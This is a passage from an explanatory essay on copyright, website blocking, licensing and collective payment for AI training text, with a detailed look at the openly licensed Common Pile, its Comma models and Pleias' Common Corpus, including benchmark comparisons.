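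- **Default blocking** happens at the network level. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for roughly a fifth of websites, began in July 2025 to block known AI crawlers on new customers' sites unless the customer chose otherwise. Its servers recognise crawlers by name, address and behaviour and refuse to send the page.
- **Pay-per-crawl**, which Cloudflare launched on the same day as a test, turns the refusal into an offer. The server answers a crawler's request with a "payment required" code and a price. If the crawler repeats the request and accepts, it gets the page, and Cloudflare collects the money for the site.

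*Consent in Crisis*, published in July 2024 by Shayne Longpre and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, is the best-known measurement of these restrictions. It audited 14,000 web domains behind three public training corpora to see what crawlers could still collect without breaking the law or ignoring site owners' requests. In about a year, robots.txt restrictions had come to cover at least 5% of all tokens in C4, one of the three corpora, and at least 28% of those from its most important and best-maintained sources. Counting terms of service as well, 45% of C4 was restricted.

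Those figures cover text that a developer who obeys website blocks could not collect again. Google built C4 from a 2019 crawl, and anybody can still download it, so the effect of a block grows only as old crawls go out of date.

News sites have gone furthest in blocking AI crawlers. The Reuters Institute at Oxford found that 48% of the most widely used news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers at the end of 2023. About two years later, BuzzStream, a marketing software company, found that 79% of leading British and American news sites blocked at least one AI training crawler. The two studies used different samples and asked different questions, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but blocking seems to have increased. BuzzStream also found that about three quarters of the sites blocked the crawler of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that supplies data to small developers. That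 was more than blocked any other crawler, and fewer than half of the sites refused to let Google use their content for AI training.

Crawlers do not always obey website restrictions. TollBit, which has a commercial interest because it sells tools for charging AI crawlers, found that the share of AI crawler requests that ignored robots.txt rose from about 3% in late 2024 to about 13% by mid-2025. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawler to get past blocks, which Perplexity disputed. A blocked developer can also buy the text from someone who already has a copy. Restrictions therefore work best against developers who identify their crawlers and comply.

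Weak copyright may be causing some of the blocking. In *A Principled Approach as the Sands Shift*, Creative Commons' chief executive, Tumadóttir (2026), argues that when copyright exceptions permit training, people who want to share on conditions have few ways to impose them, and some close off access instead. She fears this will shrink the commons. According to Hollich, Creative Commons is working on a standard contract under which libraries and similar institutions would give AI developers bulk access on agreed terms, and it plans public tests in early 2027. Such a contract would bind developers even where copyright does not, but only those who want the convenience of bulk access.

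### Who the limits actually constrain

Big developers can get past these obstacles by paying for licenses. Google reportedly agreed in 2024 to pay Reddit about $60 million a year, and the same year OpenAI signed a deal with News Corp reportedly worth up to $250 million over five years. Publishers are both suing AI companies and signing deals with them, and Tobitt (2026) keeps a running list of the suits and deals for Press Gazette in *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest*.

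In late 2024 HarperCollins offered its authors a deal in which an AI company would pay $5,000 per title for a three-year licence, shared between author and publisher. That is more than the $3,000 per book that Anthropic paid to settle piracy claims, although the settlement gave it no right to use the books again. At HarperCollins' price, licensing the 482,000 books in the Bartz case would cost about $2.4 billion, which a frontier company could consider but a university or public laboratory could not. Even the cheaper route that Alsup approved, buying and scanning paper books, takes millions of dollars and a warehouse.

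Defending a lawsuit can also be enough to put a company out of business. Ross announced in 2020 that it would close, saying the case had made it impossible to raise money, and its appeal ended almost six years later. Anthropic stayed in business after losing a ruling on more than seven million pirated copies.

If courts require permission to train on copyrighted text, the firms that governments most want to steer will be able to pay for it, and everyone else will be shut out. Some of the filings before Stein fit that pattern. According to Hendrix, the American Library Association, the Association of Research Libraries and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, all filed in support of OpenAI. They have little reason to favor the company, but fair use is the only way their own members can afford to use copyrighted text.

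Rights holders argue that AI developers don't need an exemption because they can buy licences. Copyright Alliance (2026), a group that represents creators and publishers, told Stein that there are robust licensing markets for AI training, that harm to these markets should count against fair use, and that knowingly using pirated sources should also weigh heavily against it. Its website lists licensing deals. Alsup and Chhabria both thought a lost licence fee was not a harm, because the owner is entitled to the fee only if the use needs permission, which is the question before the court. The trial judge in Ross did count harm to a potential market for legal AI training data, as *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026) describes. Each new deal makes the rights holders' argument look a little less circular, because the market is no longer hypothetical.

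Copyright owners have a weaker case when the developer is small. Pretraining needs text from millions of owners, and a start-up can't negotiate with them one by one, though it can buy a single chip from a chip maker. Copyright owners can still fairly say that a start-up's lack of money is no reason for novelists to subsidise it, since nobody expects landlords or chip makers to.

Disclosure rules, like prices, can drive out small developers. California's AB 412 would require developers to identify and disclose the registered copyrighted works in their training data. Joe Mullin of the EFF argued on Techdirt in June 2026, while the bill was before the state senate, that nobody can comply. The US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of works to check against, and owners can register some works, such as private software code, without showing them to the public. The bill covers anyone,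 including hobbyists and nonprofits, who makes a generative model available to Californians, but exempts universities and government bodies. If the bill passes, Mullin expects large companies to hire compliance staff and some small ones to give up.

An open corpus would only partly help a developer comply with AB 412. Public-domain documents do not have to be listed, but the owner of a CC BY article may well have registered its copyright, and the duty covers registered works even when their licence permits the use. The developer would still have to search for registrations, though it would start with documents that carry their source and licence.

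### Paying collectively

Collective payment is an attempt to charge for training text without millions of separate negotiations. *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), by the European think tank Open Future, sets out a detailed version for the EU. Open Future published it on 10 November, after the French AI company Mistral had called for a European levy on AI companies to pay for content. The think tank consulted Mistral and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs, but the proposal is its own.

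A company that commercially supplied access in the EU to a model trained on publicly available content would pay a percentage of its EU revenue from that access into a single fund, wherever it was based or had trained the model. In return, owners could no longer opt publicly available work out of training. Most of the money would go to creators and rights holders through collecting societies, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. A fixed part would go to libraries, archives, public broadcasters and open knowledge projects. Research and the release of open-source models would require no payment until somebody sold access to the models. Text behind a paywall would stay outside the scheme, so its owner could still refuse or negotiate.

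The percentage and the exact line for open models are still undecided. Small developers would get legal certainty and pay in proportion to their sales, and small creators would get some payment, which individual deals rarely give them. Rights holders would lose the power to refuse training on public text. A government that hopes to use copyright to slow AI training should be wary, because a levy on revenue doesn't limit how much text a developer uses. The levy does give governments a different means of control, since it applies to selling in Europe and a seller can't escape it by training abroad.

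### What an open corpus does to the bargaining

For a company that already has lawyers and licences, an open corpus mostly lowers the price of ordinary text, for the same reason that it would weaken the proposed public trust. A publisher of today's news is in a better position than one with only an archive to sell, because open corpora contain little news and users want current answers. The Wikimedia Foundation distinguishes between training and fetching pages. If judges and site owners adopt the same distinction, the valuable licences will be for live access, which an archive of free text cannot replace.

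Small and public developers gain much more from open corpora than frontier companies do. Where permission is necessary and small and public developers can't afford it, an open corpus may be their only lawful way to pretrain a model from scratch. Frontier companies can afford the costs of copyright, so open corpora change little for them.

Open corpora help both sides in copyright suits. A rights holder can point to a decent model trained on open text to argue that unlicensed copying was a choice, which undercuts OpenAI's claim that leading models would be impossible to train without copyrighted material. A developer can use the same model to argue that no single newspaper or novel adds much to training, which weakens the case for large damages. Both arguments get stronger as models trained on open text approach the frontier.

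Open Future's levy would remove companies' financial reason to prefer open text. As worded, the proposal covers any commercial model trained on publicly available content, including open corpora, so it would charge companies that use open text, just as the broad version of India's royalty would. Some of that money would reach the archives and open projects that supply open corpora, which seems fair.

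Website blocks also affect open corpora. An openly licensed page on a site that blocks Common Crawl is still free to copy, but people building a corpus may never receive it. Wikipedia avoids this problem by publishing its full text for download. A small CC BY blog whose hosting company blocks AI crawlers by default probably offers no such download, and its author may not know about the block.

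## The Common Pile and the Comma models

In June 2025, nearly two years after the Books3 takedown broke the Pile's download link, EleutherAI released the Common Pile, a successor that gives copyright owners much less to object to. Kandpal and colleagues spent two years building it with help from the University of Toronto, Hugging Face, the Allen Institute for AI and several other institutions. They argued in the announcement that copyright lawsuits had barely changed what companies train on but had made them far more secretive about it. Researchers at some companies told them they could not publish their work on training data because of lawsuits.

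A free collection of text weakens control over AI only if models trained on it perform well. To test whether they do, Kandpal and colleagues trained a series of small models that differed only in their training text. They then trained two larger models, called Comma, and compared them with well-known models of the same size.

### What the collection contains

The raw collection holds 7.6 terabytes from 30 sources. Nearly two thirds of it is code from the openly licensed part of the Stack v2, a large archive of public code repositories. US patents and patent applications make up another terabyte, and archived copies of independent wikis add 0.4 terabytes.

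The remaining 1.3 terabytes is the most varied part. It includes scientific papers, court opinions, federal regulations, British parliamentary debates, books whose copyright has expired, open textbooks, answers from Stack Exchange and chat logs from the Ubuntu software community. Kandpal and colleagues also used speech-recognition software to transcribe more than 470,000 hours of speech from 1.1 million YouTube videos whose makers had published them under CC BY.

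Ordinary web pages were the hardest to get. The team searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for pages carrying a CC BY, CC BY-SA or CC0 marker. On many pages the marker applies only to a single photograph, so the team checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand and kept the 537 where the licence covered all the text. After cleaning, this left 58 gigabytes, or about 15 billion tokens, which is about a thousandth of the size of FineWeb.

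The supply is growing, since about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later. But much of that growth may be code, which makes up most of the raw collection. The team discarded about 95% of the code before training.

### Licence laundering

An open licence is valid only if the person who applied it had the right to grant it. Reposting a copyrighted work under a licence without that right is called licence laundering. For example, a fan might copy song lyrics onto a wiki whose pages all carry CC BY-SA. The page's licence does not give a developer the songwriter's permission to train on those lyrics.

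The main safeguard was to use only sources where the team was confident that the copyright holder had supplied the licence information. This ruled out some large, convenient collections, including OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers with unreliable licence data, and YouTube Commons, a set of video transcripts. To replace the transcripts, the team picked by hand more than 2,000 channels that publish original material. They dropped wikis that seemed to consist largely of lyrics or transcripts. If a code repository had several licences, all had to be open. For open-access books, the team also looked for a licence statement printed in the book.

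Software could not reliably identify the licence of every work. Many sites show their Creative Commons licence as an image, which a text search misses. Some notices contradict themselves, such as "All rights reserved / CC-BY", and some programmers release code under "MIT-ish terms". Software has even more trouble with works in the public domain, which have no licence to detect and mostly lack any machine-readable mark of their status. The Common Pile team found licence-detection software reliable enough for code but mostly relied on trusted metadata and manual checks for everything else.

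The Common Pile also leaves out text written by language models, because nobody has settled whether a person can put an open licence on the output of a model trained on unlicensed text.

Some mislabelled text probably got through. Common Pile's *Comma v0.1-2T*, the model card for the larger Comma model, warns that the team cannot guarantee that all the training text was openly licensed. A public-domain government report may quote a book still in copyright, and owners can change the licence they offer after someone has copied the work. Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons* reports the commentator Weinberg's concern that crediting every source is difficult at this scale and that a dataset with fully cleared rights will remain a moving target. Anyone who shares the collection can include the credits, but tracing a model's answer back to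 the documents behind it is still a research problem.

The few mislabelled documents that remain matter to a company that wants legal certainty. They matter less for judging whether open text can produce good models, since removing them would probably not change the scores much.

### From raw text to a training mixture

Each source went through its own set of filters. One classifier discarded documents that were not mainly in English, and another removed the noisiest web pages. Optical character recognition (OCR), the software that turns page images into text, often garbles old type in scanned books. To catch these errors, the team measured how common each scan's words are in a very large sample of English and discarded documents full of improbable strings.

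Other filters removed toxic text, replaced email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders, and cut boilerplate such as page numbers. None screened for hazardous science, although one source includes about 1.5 million biology papers.

The team filtered code most strictly, keeping only files in 15 programming languages that classifiers rated as educational and well documented. Finally, they removed near-duplicates across the whole collection, counting two documents as the same if they shared more than 90% of their 20-word sequences. After all the filtering, 1.8 terabytes remained, a quarter of the raw collection, or about 460 billion tokens.

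Using all of the text unweighted would have meant training mostly on patents and code. To compare the sources, the team trained a separate 1.7-billion-parameter model on each large source for 28 billion tokens and tested it. The amount of text in a source was a poor guide to its quality. The team then set the weights by judgement, giving good sources more passes and weak ones fewer, with a maximum of six passes per trillion tokens of training. They assumed that the small, untested sources were good and gave most of them all six passes. An automatic method for choosing weights did no better than the weights set by judgement.

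| Source | Raw size (GB) | After filtering (GB) | Passes per trillion tokens | Share of training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code (the Stack v2) | 4,775 | 260 | 2 | 13.0% |
| US patents | 1,003 | 661 | 0.25 | 4.1% |
| Independent wikis | 438 | 14 | 4 | 1.4% |
| Openly licensed web pages | 260 | 58 | 6 | 8.7% |
| Scientific papers (peS2o) | 188 | 183 | 6 | 27.4% |
| Biomedical papers (PubMed Central) | 159 | 147 | 1 | 3.7% |
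| Stack Exchange | 104 | 90 | 6 | 13.5% |
| Wikipedia and its sister sites | 91 | 57 | 6 | 8.6% |

Patents fell from 36% of the filtered text to 4% of the models' training text, while one collection of scientific papers supplied more than a quarter. The four collections of older books together made up about 2%. The century-old books that OpenAI mentioned to the House of Lords are therefore a very small part of what a developer can lawfully use without asking permission. The older books' low share may partly reflect bad scanning. Kandpal and colleagues say that the text of many of the nearly 300,000 digitised books in the collection came from old OCR software, and that current tools would improve it a lot.

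### Small models that differ only in their text

Comparing finished models is a poor way to judge training text, because the models also differ in design and in the skill of their developers. Kandpal and colleagues avoided this problem by reusing the FineWeb team's set-up for choosing filters. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models of the same design on 28 billion tokens from each of seven datasets, then tested them on multiple-choice questions without worked examples.

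The scores below are percentages of correct answers. The last column shows roughly what guessing would earn.

| Test | Common Pile mixture | Common Corpus | The Pile | OSCAR | FineWeb | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 29.5 | 27.0 | 27.8 | 27.6 | 29.1 | 25 |
| ARC (school science) | 38.0 | 34.2 | 37.0 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 25 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 32.4 | 30.2 | 28.6 | 30.4 | 34.2 | 25 |
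| SocialIQA (social situations) | 39.4 | 37.7 | 38.2 | 39.7 | 40.3 | 33 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 29.6 | 26.4 | 31.5 | 32.1 | 33.6 | 20 |
| PIQA (practical tasks) | 65.8 | 61.0 | 66.8 | 69.7 | 73.4 | 50 |
| HellaSwag (what happens next) | 39.9 | 33.6 | 35.8 | 40.8 | 48.2 | 25 |

The Common Pile mixture beat the earlier open corpora Common Corpus, the Open License Corpus and KL3M on every test. Common Corpus is about as large but has much less English. The other two are not in the table because they scored about the same as Common Corpus or lower.

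This part of the comparison slightly favors the Common Pile, because the team weighted its sources using scores on this same group of tests, and the older open corpora were not tuned this way. But the lead is so consistent that tuning probably doesn't explain all of it.

The Common Pile mixture seems to have been as good as FineWeb, the best web text, for academic questions, but it did worse on the other five tests. Kandpal and colleagues write that their mixture did best on MMLU and ARC, but their detailed scores show a tie on ARC and a lead of 0.4 points on MMLU, where every model was only a few points above guessing. FineWeb led by 8 points on both HellaSwag and PIQA and by 4 on CommonsenseQA. OSCAR, a web corpus with little filtering, also did better than the Common Pile mixture on those three.

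HellaSwag asks a model to choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and PIQA asks which of two ways of doing a practical task would work. People write about such things informally. Kandpal and colleagues cite Alexander Wettig and others, who found that HellaSwag scores depend most on text about subjects such as hobbies and sport, and on formats such as tutorials and personal blogs. The Common Pile has very little such text. Its recipe site, Foodista, supplies 0.012% of the training mixture, and its news sites supply 0.04%. Funders often require scientists to publish openly, but hobby bloggers rarely think about licences.

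In their announcement, Kandpal and colleagues offer another explanation, that FineWeb starts from a far larger pool and can keep only the best of it. Both explanations are probably partly right, but they lead to different advice. If the problem is quantity, any new open text will help. If it is the kind of text, more patents or court opinions won't raise the HellaSwag score, and ordinary people will have to be persuaded to openly license their everyday writing. The scores fit a problem with the kind of text better, because a general shortage of good text should also have hurt the model on MMLU and ARC.

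Kandpal and colleagues also tested whether the mixture's scores depended on a small set of human-written practice tasks, such as questions with answers, that the other datasets did not deliberately include. When they trained another model without those tasks, the HellaSwag score dropped from 39.9 to 37.6, and most other scores barely changed.

### Comma at seven billion parameters

Models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 28 billion tokens are too weak to be of much use. Comma has 7 billion parameters, the same size as the smaller Llama models Meta released in 2023. Kandpal and colleagues trained one version on 1 trillion tokens and another on 2 trillion. The longer run used 512 AMD chips and took about 8 × 10²² arithmetic operations, by a standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

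Both runs ended with a short "cool-down" on the best sources. For the 2-trillion-token version, the team trained on the same mixture twice, so some small sources were repeated up to 16 times, 12 in the main stage and 4 in the cool-down. The team thinks this much repetition hurt the model's performance and that a mixture designed for 2 trillion tokens would have worked better.

Comma's developers compared it with models of the same size and training budget, mostly from 2023 and early 2024, that other developers had trained on unlicensed text. Qwen3 8B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025 after training it on 36 trillion tokens, served as an upper reference. The overall average below covers eleven tests, including two, HumanEval and MBPP, that require the model to write short programs. The last column excludes those two.

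| Model | Tokens (trillions) | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA | HumanEval | Average, 11 tests | Average without code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 1 | 34.8 | 76.2 | 77.2 | 19.9 | 53.4 | 59.9 |
| MPT-7B | 1 | 30.2 | 77.6 | 77.3 | 27.3 | 54.3 | 59.7 |
| **Comma 1T** | 1 | 42.4 | 62.6 | 70.8 | 36.5 | 54.7 | 58.9 |
| OLMo Twin 7B | 2 | 28.2 | 73.4 | 77.9 | 18.2 | 51.6 | 58.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 45.8 | 76.2 | 76.7 | 26.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 |
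| **Comma 2T** | 2 | 49.8 | 64.4 | 72.5 | 44.2 | 57.4 | 60.6 |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 2 | 48.5 | 74.1 | 77.8 | 43.1 | 58.8 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 94.5 | 71.3 | 69.1 |

The Comma model trained on 1 trillion tokens had the highest average score in its comparison group, ahead of Llama 1, which Meta trained partly on the pirated Books3 collection. The model trained on 2 trillion tokens ranked second, behind DeepSeek and ahead of Llama 2 and OLMo.

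The averages slightly overstate Comma's performance because its advantage comes from programming. Without the two code tests, Comma 1T falls about a point behind Llama 1 and Comma 2T about a point and a half behind Llama 2. The older models had less code in their training text, though any developer could have added more, since a great deal of good code is openly licensed. The margins at 1 trillion tokens are also small. Averaging ten saved copies of Comma from the end of training, a standard technique, raised its score by 1.1 points, almost its whole lead over Llama 1. Comma 1T was best on five of eleven tests. The paper reports that it was best on more than half, but that count leaves out two rival models, OpenLLaMA and StableLM.

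Overall, Comma performs roughly as well as the models it is compared with. It does better at code and usually at exam questions, but worse at questions about everyday situations.

On HellaSwag, Llama 1 scored 76.2 after training on 1 trillion tokens, and Qwen3 scored only 77.0 after 36 trillion. More training seems to add little on this test once the training data includes enough ordinary web text. Comma scored 62.6 after 1 trillion tokens and 64.4 after 2 trillion, so training on the same open text again closed little of the gap. This fits the explanation that the Common Pile lacks the kinds of writing that help on this test, and suggests that the weakness would persist in a larger model trained on the same collection.

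The other big differences between Comma and Qwen3, on MMLU and code, probably have more to do with training budget and newer methods. Comma 2T scored 49.8 on MMLU, against 77.0 for Qwen3. Kandpal and colleagues caution that nobody can reliably compare models whose training budgets differ by a factor of 18 or 36. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of open text from that of less training.

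Another weakness of the parity result is that Comma benefited from what developers have learned since 2023 about choosing training text, while its rivals did not. A 7-billion-parameter model trained today on 2 trillion tokens of FineWeb would probably beat Comma, as FineWeb beat the Common Pile mixture in the controlled test. The 7B results show that a developer using only open text in 2025 could match what good laboratories did with unlicensed text one or two years earlier, but the small-model results suggest that open text is still a few points behind the best unlicensed text available at the same time.

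Even this limited result matters for OpenAI's claim. Llama 2 was among the best models that anyone could download in 2023, and a group of academics and volunteers has now roughly matched its 7-billion-parameter version without needing permission that anyone could refuse. Nobody has tried to train a leading model this way, so the claim remains untested for those models.

The scores seem fairly robust to changes in the training setup. The team repeated the 1-trillion-token run twice, once with a larger batch size and once with the material reordered so that the first third was mostly patents. These runs averaged 53.8 and 53.5, against 53.6 for the main run without the averaging trick.

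Both Comma models are only pretrained, with no training to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. Kandpal and colleagues say they are looking for openly licensed data for that training.

### Other groups' results

The best outside check on the Comma mixture comes from a paper promoting a competing dataset. In *MixtureVitae*, Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 300 billion tokens each, about ten times as many as in the earlier small-model test, and included the Comma mixture among their baselines. Their own dataset combines openly licensed text with government websites, some less clearly licensed pages and a large amount of model-written practice material.

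Models trained on the Comma mixture again did worse than those trained on the main web corpora on HellaSwag, PIQA, OpenBookQA and Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Models trained on MixtureVitae did no better than Comma on these four, even though MixtureVitae includes web pages that Comma's stricter rules exclude.

Nguyen and colleagues also confirmed the Comma mixture's strength in code. On MBPP, the model trained on the mixture solved 22% of the problems, while models trained on 300 billion tokens of web text such as C4 and DCLM solved 1% or none. They had no reason to make Comma look good, so this is fairly strong support.

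The Comma model solved 6% of the problems on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, and the web-trained models solved 2% or 3%. The model trained on MixtureVitae solved 53%. In a smaller experiment, the score fell from 47% to 3% when the researchers removed the instruction and maths material from the training data. At this size, then, the Comma model did poorly at maths because it lacked worked problems, which people or other models can write to order, not because it lacked the web's copyrighted pages.

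Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether their models would comply with harmful requests. On one set of prompts, the model trained on the Comma mixture complied 92% of the time, compared with 86% for a model trained on Nvidia's filtered web corpus and 71% for one trained on the English part of Common Corpus. The exact ranking means little, because none of these models had safety training and models this small give little real help. But training on openly licensed text did not stop the models from complying with most of these prompts.

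A second group has trained its own model on the Common Pile. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), a paper about reducing the copyright risk of language models, describes TinyComma, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on 169.5 billion tokens. The paper reports that TinyComma was the best open model of its size in the researchers' tests, though weaker than the 7B Comma models. This shows that outsiders can train a respectable model from the published files, which matters if the collection is to count as something nobody can withhold.

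Kandpal and colleagues called the collection version 0.1 to signal that larger versions would follow, but Common Pile's Hugging Face page lists only that version and the two 7B models. Nobody seems to have published a larger model trained from scratch on this text alone.

### How far this much text would stretch

One reason may be that there is too little text. To match Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens, a developer would have to repeat the filtered Common Pile nearly 80 times, and Kandpal and colleagues suspected diminishing returns at 16 passes over their smaller sources. A larger model makes the shortage worse. A developer who used a hundred times the compute of Comma 2T, with ten times the model size and ten times the text, would need about 20 trillion tokens, more than 40 times what the filtered collection holds.

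Developers who accept unlicensed text do not have this problem. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) reports that Marin, a project that trains models in the open, began its latest large run with 152 downloadable datasets containing 25.25 trillion tokens. Removing duplicates cut only about 2 trillion. The filtered Common Pile is less than 2% of that starting pool.

More open text exists than these 460 billion tokens. Kandpal and colleagues kept only English text and code in 15 programming languages, and they discarded most of the code they had collected. They also searched only about half of Common Crawl's snapshots, though they expected the rest to add only modestly. A developer who needed more text could relax some of these limits, with some loss of quality, or look for open text in other languages and in archives that nobody has scanned well.

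## Common Corpus and the supply of open text

Pleias, a start-up in Paris, has gathered more open text from non-English sources and old archives than anyone else. Version 2.5 of its collection, Common Corpus, holds about 2.27 trillion tokens, including more than a billion in each of 33 languages, according to Techdirt's *An Open Training Set For AI Goes Global*. The collection is nearly five times the size of the filtered Common Pile. It is the best available evidence of how much open text exists, and so of how large a model someone could train without asking permission.

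### Six collections

Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Common Corpus*, describe an earlier version with almost exactly two trillion tokens, which they divide into six collections.

| Collection | Tokens (billions) | Share | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Culture | 886 | 44% | Books and newspapers out of copyright |
| Open Government | 407 | 20% | Patents, court opinions, EU law, company filings |
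| Open Code | 283 | 14% | Program code under free licences |
| Open Science | 281 | 14% | Research papers and theses |
| Open Web | 73 | 4% | Wikipedia, Wikisource, Stack Exchange, YouTube transcripts |
| Open Semantic | 68 | 3% | Wikidata facts turned into sentences |

Public-domain works make up 57% of the tokens, and CC BY documents about a seventh. A little under half of the corpus is in English, followed by French with 275 billion tokens and German with 112 billion.

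The corpus is less useful to most developers than its total size suggests. US patent office files make up half of Open Government, and the Common Pile gave patents its lowest weight. Open Semantic consists of database entries written out as phrases, such as "Franz Liszt country of citizenship Kingdom of Hungary". The mix of languages reflects what Western libraries hold, not how many people speak each language. Latin has 36 billion tokens, sixteen times as many as Chinese.

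### Old print and bad scans

Open Culture is the largest collection and the hardest to use. Newspapers alone account for at least 370 billion of its tokens, and software had to extract nearly all of that text from images of old, stained or badly set pages.

Langlais and colleagues give an example from the *Mercure Français* of 25 January 1793, in which a report from Stockholm contains strings such as "n k M p v riote Thorild". To measure the damage across millions of documents, they wrote a tool called OCRoscope, which runs a language detector over every sequence of seven words. The detector can identify a long text as French despite many errors, but it fails on badly garbled short sequences, so the share of failures indicates how bad the scan is. In the *Mercure* passage 41% of the sequences failed, which gives a quality score of 59%. The French National Library estimated 85% for the whole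 document, so anyone who relied on its figure would have kept this page as fairly clean text.

Pleias also trained models to repair the scans. One of them, OCRonos, is a version of Meta's Llama 3 8B that restores broken passages. It is generally faithful to the original, but on very damaged pages it can rewrite more than it corrects, so some of the resulting text is the model's own. The Common Pile team's doubts about licensing model-written text apply here, because Meta trained Llama 3 on unlicensed works. A strict reader of licences might therefore question the legal status of the most heavily repaired pages, even though the originals are two centuries old.

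In *The German Commons*, Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues (2025) faced the same problem with German newspapers. They decided against repairing the text with language models, citing the cost and the risk that a model would invent text or misread historical language. Instead, they used simple rules to fix spacing and hyphens, and discarded documents with too many odd characters or broken words.

Even with good scans, the text would be old, because copyright in most of Europe lasts for 70 years after the author's death. Pleias therefore had to find out when authors died, partly by matching names against Wikidata. When it could not identify an author, it generally used a cutoff of 1884, which allows 70 years for the rest of the author's life and another 70 for the copyright. This cautious rule removes most text from the 20th century. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper et al., 2026)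 found that the 8 billion Dutch tokens in Common Corpus were mostly about 140 years old.

Old text can still help a model. It is varied in style, and Langlais and colleagues point out that people often ask chatbots for fiction and poetry, which are scarce in web corpora. But Clayoquot and Bayer (2025) note in *Wikipedia's political bias; "Ethical" LLMs accede to copyright owners' demands* that the Common Pile team, based on tests of each large source, gave its lowest weight to patents and two collections of old scans. A trillion tokens of 19th-century newsprint are probably much less useful to a developer than a trillion tokens of recent web pages.

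### The open data paradox

Common Corpus shares very little with the web corpora that most developers use. Langlais and colleagues compared it with the 1,000 largest domains in FineWeb and found that less than 2% of pages and 1% of domain names overlapped. One reason is that crawlers mostly fetch web pages, such as a paper's abstract page, while Pleias collected the full PDF. The check covers only the biggest sites and would miss a text that appears at two different addresses, so the true overlap may be somewhat higher. Even so, Common Corpus seems to be almost entirely new to a developer who already has FineWeb, and would add about 15% to it.

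Langlais and colleagues use the term "open data paradox" for the fact that the largest sources of open text are hard to find online and even rarer in the leading training sets. Libraries, courts and statistical offices publish their text in PDF archives, bulk downloads and searchable catalogues, which crawlers that follow links from page to page seldom reach. The supply of open text therefore can't be estimated from its share of a web crawl. Collecting the text requires finding each archive, writing software for its format, and often asking the institution for a copy.

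That last step lets some institutions withhold texts even when copyright doesn't apply. A public-domain book may exist only on paper or on a library's private server. HathiTrust, a digital library shared by American universities, holds roughly seven million volumes that are in the public domain in the United States, but the libraries' contracts with Google, which scanned most of them, limit bulk copying. Harvard's Institutional Books, released in June 2025, contains 242 billion tokens from nearly a million volumes, or about 246,000 tokens each. At that rate, HathiTrust's public-domain volumes would contain about 1.7 trillion tokens, including the many titles that Harvard, Pleias and others have already released.

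### Disputed licence records

Common Corpus takes most of its scientific papers from OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research papers that lists their licences and links to the full text. Pleias kept the papers that OpenAlex marked as CC BY, CC BY-SA or public domain. They total 192 billion tokens, two thirds of Open Science and about a tenth of the whole corpus.

Kandpal and colleagues left OpenAlex out of the Common Pile because of its licence data, and they objected to its use in Common Corpus. They also complained that Common Corpus does not keep full licence details for every document. Borrego and Urbano (2025), in *OpenAlex*, found gaps and inconsistencies in the catalogue's records more generally. They advise users to clean the data thoroughly, though their warning concerns research evaluation, not AI training.

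Clayoquot and Bayer found other problems in the records of Common Corpus. Thousands of rows had vague licence entries such as "Various open licenses", and Wikipedia text carried a share-alike licence with no version number. Bayer had reported this more than six months earlier, and Pleias had said it planned a fix.

The later projects did not side clearly with either camp. Gienapp and colleagues and van Oort and colleagues both wanted firm licences, and both kept some papers from OpenAlex. But when Gienapp and colleagues applied stricter licensing and quality rules to the German part of Common Corpus, only 70 billion of its 112 billion tokens remained. They do not report how many tokens each type of rule removed, so the total loss of roughly 42 billion is an upper limit on how much German text had doubtful licences.

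Strict licence checks can exclude most openly licensed web text. Van Oort and colleagues helped build C5, a collection of Creative Commons-licensed pages from seven Common Crawl snapshots. Its software uses each page's structure to determine whether the licence appears in the header, in the footer or beside a single picture. C5 holds about 2.8 billion Dutch tokens. For their own corpus, they accepted only public-domain and CC BY pages with the licence in the header or footer, then checked the largest sites by hand. That left about 40 million tokens, less than 2% of the Dutch text.

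### Pleias' small models

Langlais and colleagues trained two models to show that the corpus works as training data. The smaller has 350 million parameters and was trained on about a trillion tokens. The larger has 1.2 billion parameters and was trained on about five trillion tokens, covering the whole corpus once and a filtered half of it three more times. They tested both models in many languages on three tests. The models had to choose the grammatical sentence from a pair in MultiBLiMP, the ending that fits a short story in XStoryCloze, and the more likely cause or effect of an event in XCOPA. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and random guessing would score 50%.

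| Test | Pleias 350M | Gemma 3 270M | Pleias 1.2B | Gemma 3 1B | OLMo 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBLiMP | 77.4 | 76.2 | 79.7 | 79.9 | 69.9 |
| XStoryCloze | 50.9 | 53.3 | 52.6 | 59.4 | 51.7 |
| XCOPA | 53.3 | 54.4 | 54.1 | 59.3 | 51.8 |

Langlais and colleagues conclude that their models do about as well as others of the same size. That is true for grammar, where the larger model nearly tied with Google's Gemma 3 1B, but on the other two tests it scored only a few points above guessing and clearly below Gemma. It beat OLMo 1B on all three, but the Allen Institute trained OLMo mostly on English, so multilingual tests put OLMo at a disadvantage.

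These results provide little evidence about whether open text could support a strong model. Clayoquot and Bayer make the same point about Pleias and the Comma team, whose models have at most 7 billion parameters, while some commercial models have more than a trillion. Langlais and colleagues themselves write that Common Corpus is currently large enough only for small models.

### How the supply has grown

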